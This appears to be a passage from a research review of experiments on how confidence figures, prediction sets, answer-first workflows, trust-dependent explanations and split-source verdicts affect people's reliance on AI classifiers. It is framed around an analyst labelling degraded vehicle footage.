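A meta-analysis should calculate the difference between easy and hard inputs within each experiment and then pool those differences. This avoids much of the confounding that comes from comparing separate experiments. An experiment on blurred photographs may differ from one on clear text in its participants, classifier and pay, so a gap between their results could have many causes. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, tests one possible influence at a time and treats the differences it finds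 as descriptive, partly because the influences overlap across experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues published acceptance rates by input difficulty. Their figures were too imprecise to rank the explanations, but pooling them with similar figures from other experiments could reduce that uncertainty.

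## Trials of different explanation designs

The average benefit of explanations is small, but some designs may work better than others. Researchers have varied what operators see alongside a label and when they see it. Some of these displays give no reason for the label, so they are alternatives to explanations.

### Confidence figures and feature explanations

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether showing a classifier's confidence helps people decide which of its predictions to follow. Seventy-two online workers guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. They answered first and then chose between their own answer and the classifier's. Half of them chose without seeing the classifier's answer. Half of all participants saw its confidence,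 stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers used equal numbers of cases at five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%, so many of the predictions were doubtful.

Without the confidence figure, participants chose the classifier's answer about equally often at every confidence level. When they saw the figure, they chose that answer more often if confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often if it was below 60%. This was true even of people who could not see the answer. Ingram and colleagues later found no such effect when they displayed confidence for clear or blurred photographs. The confidence figures in the income study were accurate, and participants learned after every case whether the classifier had been right, which may have taught them to use the figures.

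But showing the classifier's confidence did not make participants' final answers more accurate. When confidence was high, people usually agreed with the classifier anyway, so they had little to gain from following it more often. Cases where its confidence was low were also hard for people, whose own answers were no better than the classifier's. On average, participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the classifier 75%.

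The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second classifier without marital status, the most informative fact, and telling them that the classifier lacked it. This made little difference, perhaps because the second classifier was almost as accurate as the first (83% against 84% on test data).

With the dusty frame, too, a low confidence figure can warn the analyst that "supply truck" may be wrong, but the analyst still has no better answer to give. The warning is useful only if the analyst can do something else, such as look at other footage.

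Nine more people did the same task with an explanation in place of the confidence figure. The explanation was a bar chart showing how much each fact counted towards a higher or lower income. People could have worked out the classifier's confidence from the chart, because the bars for and against nearly cancel out when confidence is low. But they followed low-confidence predictions as often as high-confidence ones, as did people who saw only the prediction. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that people checked whether the main reason was sensible and did not add up the bars. Marital status is a sensible reason for predicting a high income, and it often topped the chart whether confidence was high or low. The explanation did not improve accuracy either, although a group of nine is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

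Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou report early evidence in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people can make better decisions when an AI appears more confident than it is. Exaggerated confidence could help people who give too little weight to good advice, but it would be dangerous on inputs that the classifier often gets wrong, where operators need to know that it is unsure.

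### Classifiers that report doubt on unfamiliar images

Engineers can make a classifier less likely to label an unfamiliar vehicle with high confidence. They add images from outside its classes to the training data and change the training objective so that the classifier learns to give these images low confidence. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their colleagues have tested how people work with such "calibrated" classifiers.

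In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues gave 130 people 15 seconds to check the labels on each page of 15 photographs of cats and dogs. A green border meant the classifier's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Some participants worked with an ordinary classifier, which showed high confidence whether it was right or wrong. The others worked with a calibrated one, whose confidence matched its accuracy better.

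After the experiment, participants described it in their own words. Those with the calibrated classifier wrote more than four times as often that it was accurate when it was confident, and they expressed distrust about half as often. More of them also used the colours to decide where to look. One started to lose money, then decided to "just focus on the images with the yellow border". These are counts of comments, without significance tests. Every photograph showed a cat or a dog, so the experiment did not test the unfamiliar images for which engineers developed these classifiers.

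Harris, Capiola and colleagues included unfamiliar images in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. They gave 130 people 18 seconds to check each page of 15 labels, five of which were wrong. The five mistakes were squirrels and other small mammals that the classifier had never learned to recognise for half of the participants, and misread cats and dogs for the other half. Every mistake had a yellow border in both groups.

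| | Unfamiliar animals | Misread cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected per page, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Seconds to correct a mistake | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Rated understanding of how the classifier works (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 2.85 |

People who saw unfamiliar animals felt that they understood the classifier better, and they worked faster. Their comments suggest that this was because they found it obvious that a classifier trained on cats and dogs would fail on a squirrel. People who saw misread cats and dogs had to guess whether the lighting, the angle or the breed had caused the mistake. But the people who saw unfamiliar animals corrected slightly fewer mistakes. Ratings of the classifier's performance and willingness to rely on it did not differ significantly.

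Harris and colleagues suggest that people became complacent because the flags on unfamiliar animals were so obviously right. They also warn that the difference is small and could be due to chance. The two groups saw different photographs, which could also have affected the result. Nobody worked without flags, so the experiment cannot show how much the flags helped. The researchers also did not report how often people changed correct labels.

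The squirrels were unfamiliar to the classifier but not to people, who could see that they were neither cats nor dogs. An analyst, however, may not recognise a new military vehicle. With a flag, the analyst would still know to doubt the label, but might not be able to suggest a better one.

A classifier's mistakes seem to harm operators' trust and performance more when it reports high confidence than when it reports low confidence. In *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025), each participant worked with several image classifiers that differed in accuracy and confidence. In most cases, participants trusted the classifiers with high confidence and low accuracy less than the others, worked more slowly with them and made more mistakes. Harris and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which people performed better and worked faster with calibrated classifiers than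 with ordinary ones.

### A set of labels instead of one

A classifier can also show uncertainty by giving the operator several possible labels. Engineers can use a method called conformal prediction to set how many. They take labelled images that they did not use to train the classifier. For each image, they add up the probabilities of the possible labels, from highest to lowest, until they have included the true label. They then find the total that would have been high enough to include the true label for, for example, 95% of these images. For a new image, the software lists labels from most to least probable until their probabilities reach that total.

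Suppose the probabilities of the listed labels must total at least 96%. On a sharp frame, "supply truck" has a probability of 98%, so the analyst sees only that label. On a dusty frame, the probabilities are 50% for a supply truck, 30% for a rocket launcher, 12% for a fuel tanker and 5% for a bus. The analyst sees all four, because the first three total only 92%. The list shows what else the vehicle could be and how unsure the classifier is, but it gives no reason for any of the labels.

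The 95% figure is an average over many images, and it holds only if new images resemble those the engineers used to set the total, so it may not hold when dust or blur affects the images. If a vehicle belongs to none of the classifier's classes, no list can include the right label.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested such lists with 600 people. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing freely from a very large number of possible labels. Four photographs were ordinary. The researchers had degraded the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost, which made the classifier much less accurate. Participants saw either no prediction, the most probable label with its probability, the ten most probable labels with their probabilities, or a conformal prediction set.

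On ordinary photographs, prediction sets offered no advantage, and people were less accurate with them than with some of the other displays. On degraded photographs, people labelled more accurately with prediction sets, especially when the sets were small. This is some of the most direct evidence that a design can help on degraded inputs but not on easy ones. The sets grew longer on degraded photographs and still usually included the true label, even though the degradation might have broken the 95% guarantee.

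Long lists are the main drawback. The researchers also calculated sets for 25,000 ordinary photographs. Nearly 14,000 of the sets had at most one label, but more than 1,700 had over 45. Reading 45 labels takes effort, and a list that long gives an operator little information except that the classifier is uncertain.

Participants did not seem to notice the benefit. When asked how much they would pay to use their display again, they gave similar amounts for each kind and, if anything, undervalued the prediction sets. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues describe a much smaller experiment by Babbar and colleagues, in which people reported more trust with prediction sets than with a single label. With only 15 people per group, that experiment was probably too small to detect a difference in accuracy.

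### Making operators answer first

Operators who see a label at once may accept it without thinking. Designers can try to prevent this with "cognitive forcing", changing the procedure so that people have to think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos proposed doing this by delaying the AI's suggestion, showing it only on request, or requiring people to give their own answer first.

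*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that work the third version, the two-step workflow, reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did, but people reported less trust in the AI. It also describes an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had to answer first.

Spillner and colleagues found the opposite in a study of 298 people. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted which students would drop out. They saw each student's grades, exams and background, along with an AI's prediction. About half had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction. In both this group and the rest, about half also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. The AI was simulated and was wrong on four of the 15 students, and participants did not learn the right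 answers during the task.

People who had to answer first were more likely to accept wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times as high (calculated from the published coefficient). They may also have accepted more predictions overall, though that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). With the extra step, the study took an average of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.8 minutes without it.

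Spillner and colleagues suggest that people became more open to the AI's view after putting effort into their own answer, although one might expect them to defend it. The study used only four wrong predictions, and the decisions had no real consequences, so the result may not apply to other tasks. But it shows that a two-step workflow does not reliably reduce overreliance.

Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance in either workflow, but their relation to trust depended on when people saw them. In the two-step workflow, where people gave a first answer before seeing an explanation, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. In the one-step workflow, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. People who have already thought about a case may see an explanation as confirming their own reasoning. This could explain some of the disagreement between earlier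 studies of explanations and trust, because only some researchers asked for a first answer.

None of these experiments tested degraded images. If an analyst cannot read a frame, a required first answer would be close to a guess, so it seems unlikely to help the analyst resist a wrong label.

### Explanations that depend on the operator's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried showing explanations only when they seemed likely to correct people's trust in an AI. When trust is too low, a reason for the AI's answer might stop people from dismissing good advice, and when it is too high, a reason against the answer might make them reconsider it.

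People with at least an undergraduate degree answered 30 science questions, and doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients. On each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers measured reliance only on problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

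Without explanations, trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Trust and reliance seem more closely linked here than in most of the earlier experiments. One likely reason is that the doctors learned the correct answer after every problem and rated their trust just before the next one.

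In the next experiment, some people saw a short supporting explanation, written by the language model GPT-4o, only when their trust was 4 or lower. They had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. Srinivasan and Thomason report that this reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low and made final decisions 10% to 19% more accurate. Showing explanations on every problem worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who always saw explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting them.

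Another group saw a "counter-explanation" when their trust was 9 or 10, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. This resembles the arguments for and against an answer that Palod and colleagues tested, but people saw it only when they were at risk of trusting too much. Overreliance fell by 10% to 23%. The sum of overreliance and underreliance also fell, so people were not just rejecting more answers regardless of whether they were right.

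A compulsory ten-second pause after the AI's answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. But a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not reduce underreliance when trust was low. The message was untrue, since the AI did no extra work, so using it in a real system would mean deceiving operators to try to raise their trust.

The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and tested both kinds of explanation together on the science questions. The table covers only problems where people had low or high trust and initially disagreed with the AI. Discrimination is calculated from the paper's combined error rate.

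| | No explanations | Explanations depending on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Discrimination, in points | 16.5 | 31.8 |

People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which few other explanation designs have achieved. One weakness of the comparison is that explanations can change people's trust, so the moments of high or low trust in one group may have involved different people and problems from those in the other. Each group also had only 30 people.

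The design would also be hard to use because the software needs an estimate of the operator's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar clues. The estimates correlated only moderately with people's trust ratings (0.51 at best) and were poor at detecting high or low trust. An analyst could rate trust after every frame, but nobody tells the analyst which labels were right, so those ratings would reflect the classifier's real performance less closely.

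A general trust rating may also fail to reflect how hard the current input is to classify. An analyst with moderate trust in the classifier would get no explanation on a badly blurred frame, although 5 out of 10 may be far too much trust for that frame. The researchers suggest also considering the AI's and the operator's confidence, but they have not tested this.

### Splitting advice by data source

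Many systems combine several kinds of data, such as a photograph and a written record, and show only the final answer. If a system also showed its conclusion from each source, an operator could see whether the conclusions agreed. Disagreement might serve as a warning on hard cases.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Participants judged whether the asking price of each of 16 cars was reasonable. The AI, GPT-5.1, gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical details. Some participants also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the details alone. Some saw written explanations, and one group saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations. The AI judged 75% of the cars correctly.

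| | Good decisions | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| Verdict split by source | 63.1% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 |
| Overall verdict explained | 63.9% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 |
| Split and explained | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of good decisions "appropriate reliance". It rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when people saw both additions. Almost all of this gain came from people accepting more verdicts, both correct and incorrect. Discrimination rose by about one point, far too little to show that people got better at spotting mistakes. Someone who accepted every verdict would have made 75% good decisions, more than any of the groups.

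Averaged over people with and without explanations, splitting the verdict improved decisions by 2.2 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.07). Explanations improved decisions by 2.9 points, which was significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned. Explanations led people to accept more right verdicts but did not clearly change how often they accepted wrong ones.

Participants accepted the AI's overall verdict more often when they saw that the two sources' separate verdicts agreed. Acceptance rose from 70.8% to 80.0% when the overall verdict was right and from 62.5% to 75.0% when it was wrong. Seeing separate verdicts that disagreed had almost no effect. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the overall verdict was right. Nobody told participants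 this. In many real systems, agreement may be a sign that the overall verdict is right, and participants may have expected the same in the experiment.

The sources were also less independent than they looked, because the same model produced both verdicts and could make the same mistake twice. Similarly, if a classifier applied the same faulty rule to footage from two cameras, the matching labels would look like confirmation to an analyst.

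Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, telling people what a conflict means for the AI's reliability, and explaining why the sources disagree. These ideas follow from the results, but the researchers did not test them. The ideas would help only if conflicts predict mistakes, and the researchers deliberately designed the experiment so that conflicts did not.

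### The best form of support depends on the task

No design is likely to suit every kind of problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on visual puzzles, in which people worked out which shape completed a pattern, and on verbal logic problems from the admission test for American law schools.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved puzzles in stages. Accuracy was 37.0% when students worked alone, 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% when they also saw an explanation. The explanation was either a heat map or a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from 2025. Seeing the explanation raised students' confidence in their own answers, which the AI's answer alone had not done, but it did not make them more accurate.

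A second experiment gave ten hard puzzles to 100 students in five groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students scored 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the probability of each possible answer made no significant difference. Students given the written explanation followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those given the probabilities followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The differences between groups were not quite significant, but this contrast is large enough to be worth testing again.

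The results for verbal logic were very different. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six of the ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
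| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the AI's own explanations, students followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Rejecting a wrong answer counted as correcting it only if the student then chose the right one, so discrimination cannot be calculated exactly from these figures. Each group had only 20 students, and all the AI's wrong answers came from the same four questions. The paper gives identical test results for accuracy and for correcting mistakes, which suggests a reporting error in one of them.

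The reason may be, according to Fok and Weld's theory, that readers can check a written argument about a logic problem line by line against the problem's text, whereas they have to translate a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes first, as Cohen and colleagues also point out. Probabilities failed on the logic problems because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Its probabilities on the puzzles were more spread out.

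The two tasks also used different AI systems and explanations, so the experiments cannot show which difference mattered. Both kinds of problem were difficult, but as with the mazes, the students had all the information they needed. The success of written explanations on logic problems is therefore weak evidence that they would help with a blurred photograph.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of its second, and had used the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. Nobody actually worked this way, but the result suggests that letting software choose which cases need a person may sometimes be better than explaining every case.

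### Designs by kind of difficulty

In most of these trials, the task was hard for reasons other than the image being poor, ambiguous or unlike the training data. The trial closest to a test on ambiguous images had radiologists judge suspicious breast images in BI-RADS category 4. The dog breeds that Nguyen and colleagues used were unfamiliar to most participants but not to the classifier. The table also includes relevant results from earlier sections. "None found" means that we found no relevant trial, though one may exist. The suggestions in the last row follow from the findings, but these trials did not test them.

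| Design | Degraded inputs | Ambiguous inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display alone | Ingram and colleagues: no clear change in trust or acceptance on blurred photographs | None found | None found |
| Classifier trained to report doubt | None found | None found | Harris and colleagues: faster work but slightly fewer mistakes corrected than on misread cats and dogs; no group without flags |
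| Set of possible labels | Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues: more accurate labels on photographs with blur, snow or frost | None found | None found |
| Heat map | Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim: better performance with maps corrected for blur | BI-RADS 4 images: more accurate diagnoses only when radiologists also saw the algorithm's certainty | Nguyen and colleagues: no clear benefit on dog breeds |
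| Similar examples | None found | None found | Nguyen and colleagues: more right and wrong labels accepted on dog breeds, and less accurate decisions |
| Answering first | None found | None found | None found |
| Explanations depending on trust | None found | None found | None found |
| Advice split by data source | None found | None found | None found |
| **Inferred advice, not tested** | Show a short list of possible labels, with other footage if there is any | Show all the plausible labels and refer the case to someone who knows the context | Flag the input, and warn operators that an unflagged label can still be wrong |
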